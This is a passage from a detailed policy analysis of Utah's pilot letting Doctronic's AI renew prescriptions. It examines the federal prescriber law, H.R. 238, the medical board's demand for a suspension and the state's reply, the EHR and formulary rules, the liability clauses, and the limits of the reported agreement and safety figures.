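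Doctronic may be able to keep operating for now as long as the FDA does not act. Gerke and her co-authors predicted that "nothing will happen" unless the agency moves against the company, which is realistic because the Act leaves enforcement almost entirely to the federal government. Patients can still sue under state law, and an injured patient's lawyer might cite the lack of FDA authorization.

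The FDA can also change its policy. It has had a new acting commissioner since November 30. A company that had moved thousands of patients into Phase 3 would have much more to lose from a change than one whose physicians still approve every renewal.

### H.R. 238, a bill to let AI prescribe

Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, wants to change section 503(b) itself. His bill, H.R. 238, would add one paragraph to it. Under U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), AI would count as a practitioner licensed by law if it met two conditions:

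- **State permission:** a statute of the state involved authorizes the AI to prescribe the drug in question.
- **FDA permission:** the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the AI through one of several routes, which include 510(k) clearance, De Novo, premarket approval and emergency use authorization.

The bill's text requires permission from both the state and the FDA, although *The Clinician's Veto* describes the requirement as permission from the state "or" the FDA. The bill would settle whether an AI can be a prescriber under federal law, and it would make FDA authorization a condition of prescribing. It does not require a physician to supervise the AI, and it lets the states and the FDA decide which drugs the AI may prescribe.

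Doctronic would not qualify today without FDA authorization, and admission to TEMPO would not be enough because enforcement discretion is not authorization. Whether Doctronic meets the state condition is less clear. Utah's sandbox law allows OAIP to sign agreements, but it does not name an AI prescriber or any drug. Doctronic could argue that a contract signed under a statute gives it permission "pursuant to" that statute, which is the bill's wording. To avoid this dispute, a state would have to pass a more specific law.

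Quarles suggests that the bill could displace programs like Utah's by moving control to the federal level, though the firm notes that states would keep a say. Each state could still refuse to let an AI prescribe, but it could no longer plausibly claim that its own waiver is enough to allow it.

Bressman takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly allow AI prescribing. That is reasonable, but an unpassed bill is weak evidence of what existing law means. According to the official description in the U.S. Congress record, the bill aims to "clarify" that AI can qualify, so a defender of the pilot could cite it to argue that existing law already allows AI prescribing.

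Schweikert introduced H.R. 238 on January 7, 2025, a year before Utah announced its pilot. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* still lists it there. It has the same operative wording as U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2023* (2023), which never became law. Unless Congress passes the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

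### A Utah renewal at a pharmacy in another state

Doctronic requires both the patient and the pharmacy to be in Utah, so its AI should not send renewals to other states. But suppose the woman who takes lisinopril travels to Nevada without her tablets and asks a pharmacy there to transfer her renewed prescription from Utah.

If the renewal was issued in Phase 1, the Nevada pharmacist has a prescription that a Utah physician reviewed and approved. Pharmacies routinely fill prescriptions from physicians in other states, and the AI's part in preparing this one should not matter much. Nevada's rules on transfers would still apply.

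A Phase 3 renewal is harder because only the AI has decided that the patient should continue the drug, even though the prescription may carry the same physician's name. Utah's promise not to enforce its licensing rules does not bind Nevada's regulators. The pharmacist would have to work out whether Nevada's definition of a prescriber can include software, and Quarles asks whether such definitions exclude AI unless a legislature expressly adds it. Even if Nevada's definition can include software, the federal prescription rule would still apply, as it does in Utah.

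Quarles also raises the pharmacist's "corresponding responsibility," the duty to judge independently whether a prescription is legitimate. This duty is strictest for controlled substances, which Doctronic's AI cannot renew, but a pharmacist who doubts the validity of any prescription has good reason not to fill it. A transferred record might also omit the note that an AI made the decision, so the pharmacist could fill the prescription without knowing there was anything to check.

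State laws that protect professional titles, such as Oregon's, do not address whether a pharmacy may fill an AI's renewal.

The simplest solution for the woman in Nevada is for a clinician licensed there to review her case and write a new prescription. Doctronic could probably arrange this through an ordinary telehealth visit.

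## Spring 2026: the medical board's demand to stop the pilot and the state's reply

Utah's medical board had no part in approving the Doctronic pilot. Its members complained to OAIP's director, Zach Boyd, at their March 19 meeting, about three months after the service started. Several objected that Doctronic was renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient and called this essentially practicing medicine without a license, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*. Members also worried about some of the drugs on the formulary and who would be liable for a mistake.

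Boyd told them individual physicians could not opt out, because the pilot was a "direct-to-consumer offering" and the choice belonged to the patient. A doctor who limits refills to bring a patient back for a blood test therefore cannot stop that patient from going to Doctronic instead. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, said he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths." He later told Perrone that the state's message to the board amounted to "no, you don't have a say in it."

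### The letter of April 20

On April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter to OAIP recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately, "pending further discussion." The signers were eight physicians and three physician assistants. Of the three members who did not sign, two represent the public and one is a clinician. About a month earlier, security researchers had reported weaknesses in Doctronic's public chatbot, though the pilot has some separate safeguards, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

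The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it supported the legislature's wish to explore AI but that people with medical backgrounds should review every proposal before launch. It argued that a renewal is a medical decision because each time someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works, and whether it is causing side effects or interacting with a new drug. Patients who skip this reassessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

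Ordinary practice is often less strict than that. In the Milwaukee clinic described earlier, a nurse handled most requests under a protocol. The long prescriptions that the American Medical Association encourages can keep a stable patient on the same drug for about 15 months without a renewal. But if renewals are that infrequent, it matters more that someone uses each one to check the treatment.

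Doctronic's interview covers most of the questions on the board's list, but it relies heavily on what the patient remembers and chooses to mention. The clinical dispute is therefore whether a patient's answers and a pharmacy record are enough for a reassessment.

### The state refuses a day later

Boyd and Mark Steinagel, the director of the Division of Professional Licensing, rejected the demand on April 21. In the Utah Department of Commerce letter, they argued mainly that the pilot was still in Phase 1. A physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so they considered the pilot already "operating safely at the standard of care." They also cited the AI's interview, the requirement that it escalate difficult cases, and OAIP's power to change or cancel the pilot.

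The state's reply is a good answer to the demand for an immediate suspension, since no prescription was going out on the AI's decision alone. It is a much weaker answer to the board's objection to the later phases, because the pilot is designed to remove the physician's approval in those phases. Even in Phase 1, the reviewing physician starts from the AI's interview and the Surescripts record and does not see a blood test that is missing from both, but can ask for more information before approving.

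Boyd and Steinagel also reminded the board that its role is advisory. In a footnote, they objected that state law allows such letters and recommendations to come only from public meetings. The department told KUER that the board's concerns appeared to be "rooted in misperceptions" and that the law had not required the state to consult the board. That may be correct, but it does not explain why officials testing a medical service left out the board that advises them on medicine.

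The two sides also disagreed about financial motives. The board had written that the state must not let "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety, and Boyd and Steinagel replied that the state had no interest in any company's profits. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI in medicine, told Perrone that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Doctronic has a financial interest too, but these motives do not show whether it is safe to renew a prescription without a recent blood test.

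Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes a blog post by Doctronic's founders, who argued that "the status quo is the biggest risk" because 125,000 people die each year from not taking their medication. Like the company's cost estimate, this figure covers people who miss doses for any reason. A fairer test would compare Doctronic's patients with what the same people would otherwise have done. Some would have gone without the drug, but others would have waited two days for their own clinic.

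Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, thought the state should suspend the pilot and redesign it. He told KUER that he saw flaws in how Doctronic collects data, so Utah might expose patients to harm without learning much.

### The board's vote and the working group

On May 21, the board dealt with the objection about public meetings. After a state official explained the open-meetings law, members voted to ratify the letter and enter it into the record (Utah Medical Board, 2026). The vote was unanimous, even though the two public members who had not signed the letter were present. They told their colleagues why they had not signed, but the minutes do not give their reasons.

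The vote made the letter an official act of the board, but the board was advisory and could not stop the pilot. Members also voted unanimously to hold a separate meeting with OAIP about how to regulate such pilots. William Hamilton, the physician who had moved to ratify the letter, said he appreciated the use of AI in medicine but was concerned about how the state had introduced it.

At the June 18 meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's minutes, James Sutton, a physician assistant, complained that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" instead of "should we do this." Mark Sendak, a physician who also advises OAIP, was more favorable and said the sandbox model helps balance regulation. Smith asked whether the board had the authority to propose a working group with OAIP.

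The group was on the board's agenda in July, and Boyd later told Fierce Healthcare that it would allow "more and better work." The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) says the group meets with it regularly and comments on proposals before approval. This gives the board much of the early access it had asked for but no veto, since OAIP and the Division still decide. The group came too late to affect the original approval of Doctronic.

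### What national physician groups asked for

The American Medical Association had objected within two days of Utah's January announcement. Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*, quotes the association's chief executive, John Whyte, as saying that physicians "must remain responsible for clinical decisions." He welcomed AI for paperwork and decision support but argued that even a small error rate could harm many people in a widely used system. This is true of any large service, including one with human prescribers, so it is more useful to ask whether the AI makes more serious errors than ordinary clinics do.

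In a June 25 letter to Smith, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independent research had shown that they were safe and effective. It did not ask Utah to suspend Phase 1. The college wanted researchers to count missed problems, medication errors, and wrong approvals and refusals, and to check whether results were worse for underserved groups. It warned that a high rate of agreement with the company's own reviewers would not be enough evidence.

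The college also raised concerns about automation bias, which could inflate the agreement rate and make the physicians' review less useful. The same problem weakened Doctronic's earlier study of urgent-care visits.

The Federation of State Medical Boards has advised its members to treat AI as a tool that assists a clinician. Its representative, Mark Staz, told the June meeting that the federation had no guidance for AI acting autonomously. Michelle McOmber of the Utah Medical Association said her group did not believe AI should replace care. She suggested first setting out what AI can currently do in medicine, then extending its use slowly.

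On May 13, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also endorsed the suspension and argued that OAIP should defer to the board on medical practice. It asked regulators to require records of when physicians override the AI, so that they would not have to assume a named physician was really checking its work. In July, Public Citizen and ten other groups wrote to the federation, asking it to press boards in other states to oppose such systems.

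### What a health record would add

On May 6, two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy issued a policy memorandum on one of the critics' main complaints. Doctronic's AI checks a patient's Surescripts record but not the electronic health record kept by the patient's doctor. The office considered whether to make access to the electronic health record a condition of the pilot.

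The office was frank about the difference. It called an EHR a "clinical narrative" and the Surescripts information a "fill record." An EHR may contain several things that could change a renewal decision:

| In the EHR | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| Laboratory results | Poor kidney function can make a patient's usual dose of metformin unsafe |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | A drug for high blood pressure may now be lowering it too far |
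| New diagnoses | Bipolar disorder matters for someone taking an antidepressant such as sertraline |
| Pregnancy | Some drugs can harm a fetus |
| Past reactions | The patient may have reacted badly to a single dose |
| Visit and hospital notes | A specialist may have stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active |

A man with diabetes who has collected his metformin on time every three months looks like a model patient in the fill record. But if his last two blood tests showed his kidneys failing, those regular fills would mean he has kept taking a dose he may no longer tolerate.

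Access to one electronic health record would not always solve this. Most hospitals and doctors' offices keep electronic records, but their systems often don't exchange them smoothly. A patient's primary care record might not include a test that a specialist ordered last month.

### The comparison with pharmacists and urgent care

OAIP's main argument against requiring an EHR was that many human prescribers work without one. Emergency departments and urgent care clinics often rely on Surescripts or on the patient's memory. Telehealth companies renew drugs for people their clinicians have never met. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, although OAIP conceded that there is little national data on how thorough these reviews are.

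The closest legal precedent is the emergency refill of a long-term drug, which most states let pharmacists dispense when they cannot reach the prescriber. Utah lets a pharmacist supply 30 days of a noncontrolled drug, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization if the patient is currently using the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. OAIP argued that an EHR requirement would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than several of these services meet.

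OAIP then acknowledged differences that weaken much of its own comparison. An emergency physician can examine the patient, measure vital signs and notice that someone looks ill. A pharmacist talks to the customer face to face and may remember them. A text conversation with an AI offers none of this. OAIP also acknowledged that past records matter most in the care of long-term illness, which is what Doctronic provides. It concluded that the comparison was "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model."

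The memorandum does not discuss another difference. A pharmacist's emergency refill keeps a patient supplied until the prescriber can be reached, whereas a Doctronic renewal replaces the prescriber's decision and can be followed by more renewals. A practice can also be common without being safe. OAIP itself cites research linking emergency departments' reliance on incomplete medication histories to prescription discrepancies, especially for patients who take many drugs.

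### Three options, and the choice of the middle one

OAIP considered three policies:

- **Option A, a firm requirement:** Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it could retrieve the patient's EHR from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth visit, after which Doctronic would keep its own record.
- **Option B, encouragement:** On a patient's first or second visit to the platform, Doctronic would recommend retrieving the EHR or booking a free telehealth visit. A patient could decline both and still get a renewal, and Doctronic would record the reason.
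- **Option C, no change:** The pilot would continue under its existing terms.

OAIP recommended Option B because it feared that Option A would shut out people whose records Doctronic could not retrieve, including many of the 22.1% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider. But Option A offered these people the free telehealth visit instead. It would have excluded only those who refused the visit or could not manage one, and OAIP had no estimate of how many there would be.

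OAIP gave three reasons for thinking Option B was safe enough. It said the formulary already left out the drugs for which an EHR matters most, and that physicians were reviewing every renewal in Phase 1. It also returned to its comparison with other services, this time calling the information available to Doctronic "comparable" to theirs. Separately, OAIP expected to learn why patients refuse to share their records, which could help the state improve record exchange generally.

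Option B is defensible in Phase 1, when a physician can hold back a renewal that needs more information. It would be much riskier in Phase 3, because a patient who declined both offers could receive a renewal without the AI or a physician having seen a test result. Doctronic's note of the reason would not make that renewal safer. The free visit would not supply old test results, though a physician could order new tests.

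### Limits on four groups of drugs

The same memorandum proposed new rules for drugs that had worried members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards:

| Drugs | OAIP's proposal |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heart rhythms | Remove them from the formulary |
| The blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, new interacting drugs and surgery, and escalate any "yes." Limit the first fill to 30 days. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that |
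| Steroids such as prednisone and methylprednisolone | Never let the AI renew a short course that tapers off. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and adrenal function |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | Require a blood test of kidney function and electrolytes within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

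These proposals are hard to reconcile with OAIP's case for Option B. A few pages earlier, the office had written that the formulary "explicitly excludes" drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. Medical Economics had reported the same exclusion in January. Yet OAIP now wanted laboratory results for four drugs on the formulary, three blood thinners and a diuretic.

OAIP's own examples of useful laboratory tests raise the same difficulty: kidney tests for metformin, liver tests for statins, and thyroid tests. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* includes metformin, five statins and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally adjust using blood tests. It also includes other diuretics, such as furosemide and spironolactone, which can disturb a patient's potassium level. OAIP proposed no specific limits for these drugs.

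The claim could be true in a narrower sense. Doctronic did leave out warfarin and lithium, which need frequent testing to keep the dose safe, whereas a stable patient on levothyroxine may need only one test a year. But a yearly test is still routine monitoring, and an AI without access to the result may renew a dose that the test has shown to be wrong. The formulary excludes some of the drugs for which an EHR matters most, but far too few to make the record unimportant.

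For blood thinners, the proposed rules would also come close to Option A. If Doctronic needs current lab results before releasing the drug, a patient who declines to share records will have to get new tests or go elsewhere.

The board's best argument for early consultation is flecainide. The review before launch left the drug on the list, and OAIP proposed removing it only after members of the two boards raised concerns in public.

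### Who is liable for a mistake

Utah's contract leaves patients free to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service could have made suing nearly pointless. OAIP found a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice." The same section denied that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, rejected liability for harm from delayed care, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a renewal, six months of fees for one drug would be $8 to $24, so the cap for most renewal patients would have been $200.

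OAIP thought these terms were incompatible with the pilot because Doctronic was, in practice, exercising the kind of clinical judgment for which doctors can be sued. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause without replacing it. For renewals in the pilot, it also wanted to remove the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and the limit on damages. A court might have refused to enforce such terms, but they could have discouraged an injured patient from looking for a lawyer.

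Doctronic's malpractice policy covers the AI, and the company says this holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor, according to Nolan. But insurance pays claims for which the company is liable; it does not set the legal standard. If the company could limit its liability to $200, its insurer would have little to pay.

It is also unclear how responsibility would be divided between the company and its physicians. In Phase 1, a patient harmed by a bad renewal can point to the physician who approved it, but in Phase 3 the physician named on the prescription may never have seen the case. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for errors that injure patients.

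The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that companies in its clinical pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. They must either carry insurance that covers the AI's clinical risks or insure themselves, though self-insurance protects patients only if the company has enough money to pay. The office also says that the licensing standards for the physicians involved are "untouched." That claim does not match Doctronic's signed contract, in which the Division agreed not to enforce some conduct rules against physicians who rely on the AI and act only as the named prescriber. The agreement does not protect those physicians from lawsuits by patients.

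To win such a case, a patient would need to know the AI's questions, the information it had and its basis for approving the drug. Doctronic keeps logs for regulators, but the contract exempts the AI from the telehealth rule that gives patients access to their medical records. For this reason, Public Citizen asked for accessible records of every AI-assisted decision.

### Which proposals the state adopted

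The state has published few details of what it adopted. OAIP's list of changes to the Doctronic contract includes the removal of flecainide and butalbital and the new way of counting prescriptions for Phase 2. The memorandum had proposed removing the two drugs but not changing the count. Perrone reported in July that the state had removed "several" drugs over safety concerns, but OAIP lists only those two.

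Other changes appear as brief headings in the office's undated slides for the medical board:

| Demand or proposal | What the state has confirmed |
|---|---|
| Suspend the pilot | Refused |
| Remove flecainide | Adopted |
| Encourage patients to share their EHR or accept a free visit | The slides list "improved EHR and continuity of care requirements," with no details |
| Add questions, tests and visits for blood thinners, steroids and chlorthalidone | The slides list a clearer process for "certain drugs," without naming them |
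| Remove the liability disclaimers | The slides list updated terms to "clarify liability," and OAIP now prohibits broad disclaimers |

The State of Utah slides suggest that officials acted on most of the memorandum in some form. Boyd can approve changes to Doctronic's safety procedures in writing without amending the main contract, so the new rules could be in force even though OAIP's list of contract changes omits them. But the published documents don't show whether Doctronic must see a recent blood test before renewing a patient's apixaban prescription.

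## What the first months of renewals showed

In May 2026, Utah published a data sheet on the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. Doctronic's own physicians had reviewed the AI's decisions. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new lab work or had a complication.

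The other percentages in the data sheet each apply to only one of these two groups. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests | How the state expressed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 66 | 91% of the 72 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and the second found renewal appropriate | 4 | Brings the total to 97% of the 72 |
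| AI recommended renewal, but neither physician found it appropriate | 2 | The remaining 3% of the 72 |
| AI escalated the case, and the physician agreed | 19 | 69% of the 28 |
| AI escalated the case, but the physician found this overly cautious | 9 | 31% of the 28 |

The first physician therefore agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases, counting both renewals and escalations. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small but did not say how many requests it included. If it included 200 recommended renewals, the 91% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

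### Where the 97% figure comes from

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). That figure leaves out the escalations, on which physicians agreed with the AI much less often. It also counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two physicians accepted it.

The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had asked for more information, such as a confirmatory laboratory result, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A second physician might also have questioned some of the 66 renewals that the first approved. Questioning 5% of them would have put about three more renewals in dispute, more than the two that now count against the AI.

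Careful doctors can disagree about whether a blood test is recent enough, which is a good reason to ask for a second opinion. In its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is useful, but the slides give neither rate. To measure agreement between doctors, two of them would have to judge the same random sample of cases independently. The disputed renewals are not a suitable sample because they were the doubtful cases.

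The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects companies to publish such a comparison every quarter, according to its *Regulatory Relief Process*. It also wants a general description of the cases in which a reviewer disagreed with the AI.

In a later pilot, Utah requires Legion Health's AI, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests before it can move to the next phase, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Both of Doctronic's figures, 91% and 97%, would fall short of that standard, although the two companies may not measure agreement in the same way.

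### Wrong approvals and needless escalations

If the AI escalates a case needlessly, the patient waits longer and a physician spends time on a routine request. If it wrongly approves a renewal, the patient may keep taking a drug that has become dangerous or stopped working. An agreement rate counts these mistakes equally, although the second is usually much worse.

In the May data, the AI escalated about nine of every 100 requests needlessly. In about six per 100, it recommended renewal when the first physician wanted more information. In about two of those six, the second physician did not find renewal appropriate either. A blood test might have shown that some of those patients were fine, but in Phase 2 the prescription would go out before a physician could ask for one.

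Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to correct for overly cautious decisions and approve more renewals. OAIP, however, wrote that it was not rushing to reduce overcaution, which it called "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget.

Suppose Doctronic simply loosened the AI's rules for escalation. Of the nine needless escalations, half might become approvals, which would help those patients. But the looser rules might also let through a tenth of the 19 cases that the AI had been right to escalate. The results per 100 requests would be:

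| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals the AI recommends | 72 | 78 |
| Cases in which the first physician agrees with the AI | 85 | 87 |
| First physician's agreement with recommended renewals | 91% | 89% |
| Recommended renewals that neither physician finds appropriate | 2.2 | 4.1 |

Overall agreement would improve while the number of unsupported renewals nearly doubled. OAIP could detect this because Doctronic must report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, but the drop from 91% to 89% could look like chance in a few hundred cases.

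Doctronic could avoid this trade-off by making the AI better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones, for example by giving it laboratory results. Oskowitz also spoke of learning how well the system can distinguish subtle differences between diseases. Doctronic would need to test any changed system again, because the May figures come from the current one.

### The number of requests through September

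The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the next figures, which Doctronic had reported to the state, and KUER published them on October 22. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic's summary.

That is at most 26%, which is hard to reconcile with the 72% in the May data unless the two figures count different things. Many requests probably ended before the AI made a medical decision. A patient might give up, fail the identity check, upload an unreadable label or ask for a drug not on the list. If the 600 are renewals the AI recommended, and it still recommended renewal in 72% of the cases it assessed, it assessed about 830 requests. The agreement rates would then exclude the nearly 1,500 requests that ended earlier.

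The volume is also far below the tens of thousands of first-year patients that Oskowitz had thought possible in January.

In 13 of the renewals that physicians had reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. That is about 2.2% if physicians reviewed all of the nearly 600 renewals, or 3%, the same as the May result, if they reviewed about 430. Even with 600 reviews, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.7%.

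At a rate of 2.2%, Phase 2 would produce about 22 such renewals for every 1,000 prescriptions, and a physician would find them only after they had reached a pharmacy. Most might do no harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its early status report that Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk, and that none exceeded "minor-to-moderate risk." But the report came out about three months after launch, so those ratings cannot cover all 13 cases.

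Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Each medication group needs 250 filled prescriptions before OAIP can consider it for Phase 2. With fewer than 600 filled in total by the end of September, at most two groups could have reached 250.

If the groups are the formulary's nine classes, the whole list needs at least 2,250 prescriptions. At the average pace of those nine months, that would take almost three years, even if requests were spread evenly across the classes. The sandbox law limits a pilot to three years.

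### What an absence of serious incidents can prove

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to OAIP. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company has since claimed to have had no adverse events. This record is reassuring, but it is short, so the true rate of harm could still be fairly high.

If each renewal has the same probability *p* of causing a serious incident, and the renewals are independent of each other, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is:

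**(1 − p)ⁿ**

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one incident. For large *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Renewals with no serious incident | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 12 in 1,000 |
| 600 | 0.5%, or 5 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
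| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Doctronic had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, too few to rule out a rate of one serious incident per 200 renewals. The true rate may be far lower, but a rate of one in 200 would mean 500 serious incidents a year for a service handling 100,000 renewals annually. This calculation should not use all 2,317 requests, because most did not end in a renewal by the AI.

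The limit for any one kind of drug is weaker. If the 600 renewals were spread evenly over nine classes, each class would have about 67, and the upper limit would be about 4.5%. Blood thinners have only five entries on the list, so they may well have had fewer renewals. A clean record made up mostly of renewals for allergy tablets and blood pressure drugs would be poor evidence that the AI can safely renew apixaban.

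The calculation also assumes that somebody notices and reports every incident. Doctronic has to report only the harm it learns of. If OAIP heard about one serious incident in ten, the upper limit for 600 renewals would rise from 0.5% to 5%. Repeat customers weaken the estimate too. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so the renewals come from fewer patients, and someone who gives the AI a mistaken medical history may repeat the mistake each time.

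More importantly, the record reflects the AI and a physician working together. Physicians in Phase 1 can stop a bad renewal before it reaches the pharmacy, as they presumably did with the 13 that both reviewers questioned. The absence of incidents is therefore little evidence of what would happen without this check. The rate at which physicians rejected the AI's recommendations, which was above zero, is better evidence.

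Patients who try to deceive the system are a separate risk. Outside security testers found that these patients might be able to exploit its weaknesses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. Even a large number of ordinary renewals would provide little evidence about this risk, because most patients have no reason to attack the system.

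### What the reviewers could not see

The physicians judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered, so their agreement is only as reliable as that information.

Suppose a woman takes levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and a blood test last month showed that her dose is now too high. She feels well and tells the AI so, and her pharmacy record shows regular fills. The AI recommends renewal. A physician who doesn't ask for the test result may approve the renewal on the same information, and the case will count as agreement. Better access to records could lower the agreement rate at first, because reviewers would catch mistakes they now miss.

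Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues (2026) raised this problem in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on August 31. They found no evidence in the public materials that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. The system can still escalate a case because a test result is missing, and the May data suggest it sometimes did. But it can do so only if it can determine that the patient needs the test, and it cannot detect an abnormal result it has not received.

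### No comparison group and little evidence of benefit

Even a perfectly measured error rate would not alone show whether Doctronic is safer than an ordinary clinic. A busy doctor approving a long queue of requests might make more mistakes than the AI, or fewer. OAIP could compare the two by giving reviewers a mixed batch of renewals from Doctronic and from clinics, without telling them which were which.

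Comparing what happens to the patients afterwards would be harder, because people choose to use Doctronic and may differ from other patients in ways that affect their health. Someone comfortable with an online service may be younger than average, and someone without a regular doctor may have gone longer without a checkup. In its May policy memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that nobody could yet describe the safety and effectiveness of AI renewals with confidence, partly because of this "unknown self-selection bias."

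According to the memorandum, the pilot's monitoring is designed to close the gap. Monitoring can show who uses the service and how often reviewers object, but not how the same people would have fared without it. A randomized trial could show that, as could a careful comparison with similar patients who renewed through their own clinics.

There is even less evidence on benefits. OAIP hopes the pilot will shorten waits, help people in rural areas and lead more patients to take their drugs as prescribed. In its status report, it acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet and planned to measure most of them in later phases. It had heard favorable comments about the service's round-the-clock availability, support for several languages and immediate answers. Some pharmacists found the service convenient when a patient needed a new authorization.

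Pavelle calls repeat use "off the charts." That suggests people who get through the process like it, but it does not show that they take their medicine more regularly. OAIP could test this by using pharmacy records to compare how long patients went without their drugs before and after they joined, and by doing the same for patients outside the pilot. It would also need to know why so many requests ended without a renewal, since those patients may have gained nothing.

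### The *JAMA Health Forum* critique and the state's review

Michelle Mello of Stanford had identified several of these gaps before any results were public, in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, published in *JAMA Health Forum* on March 19, 2026. She credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards and wrote that it deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand," according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But she objected that there was little evidence before launch of how well the system performed, with Doctronic relying mainly on its study of 500 urgent-care visits. She also found no plans to evaluate the system independently after launch or to make the company's results public.

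The state has partly answered the last objection. The May data sheet made public the agreement rates that had been missing in March, and OAIP described the overly cautious decisions frankly. But percentages are hard to judge without the number of cases, and the later counts became public only because journalists reported them.

The state has also started an independent review. Ten volunteer clinicians, who are not official auditors, are checking Doctronic's figures and had not finished as of November 19, according to Nonalgorithmic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its FAQ that it verifies companies' key figures and that state law requires it to audit them.

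The volunteers do not have Doctronic's financial interest in the result, so they can test whether its physicians were too lenient. If they judge cases without seeing the earlier verdicts, they could also show how often doctors agree, a figure that is still missing. But if they receive only the interview and prescription record, they will lack the same information the first reviewers lacked. They would need patients' full records to find a missed blood test, and follow-up with patients to find harm.

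Mello was also concerned that automatic renewals could cause patients to miss a chance for preventive care. A review of renewal decisions cannot show whether this is happening, because a man's blood pressure drug may be entirely appropriate even if the visit he skipped might have led to a cancer screening. OAIP would have to track whether Doctronic's patients see a clinician less often than before.

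Courts also have not settled her question about who answers for mistakes, mainly because hardly anyone has brought them such a case, as she explained in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). In May, OAIP proposed removing certain liability terms for renewals, but in August Jaiswal and colleagues still found two of them, along with a requirement of individual arbitration, which would keep disputes out of court. The state lists updated terms among its changes to the pilot, so the researchers may have read an older version or general terms that do not apply to the pilot.

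Mello also warned of "scope creep," in which a company changes a product substantially after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The concern applies to Doctronic, which plans to tune the AI to approve more renewals and hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown that the system is safe.

Utah has since promised more outside checking. On October 5, it announced outside evaluators and several new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). OAIP states in its FAQ that third parties will vet new proposals, but not whether they will also vet changes to a system already in use. Mello may have some influence over that, since the State of Utah lists her as a member of its health care AI advisory group.

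## Utah's later prescribing pilots and the response of other states

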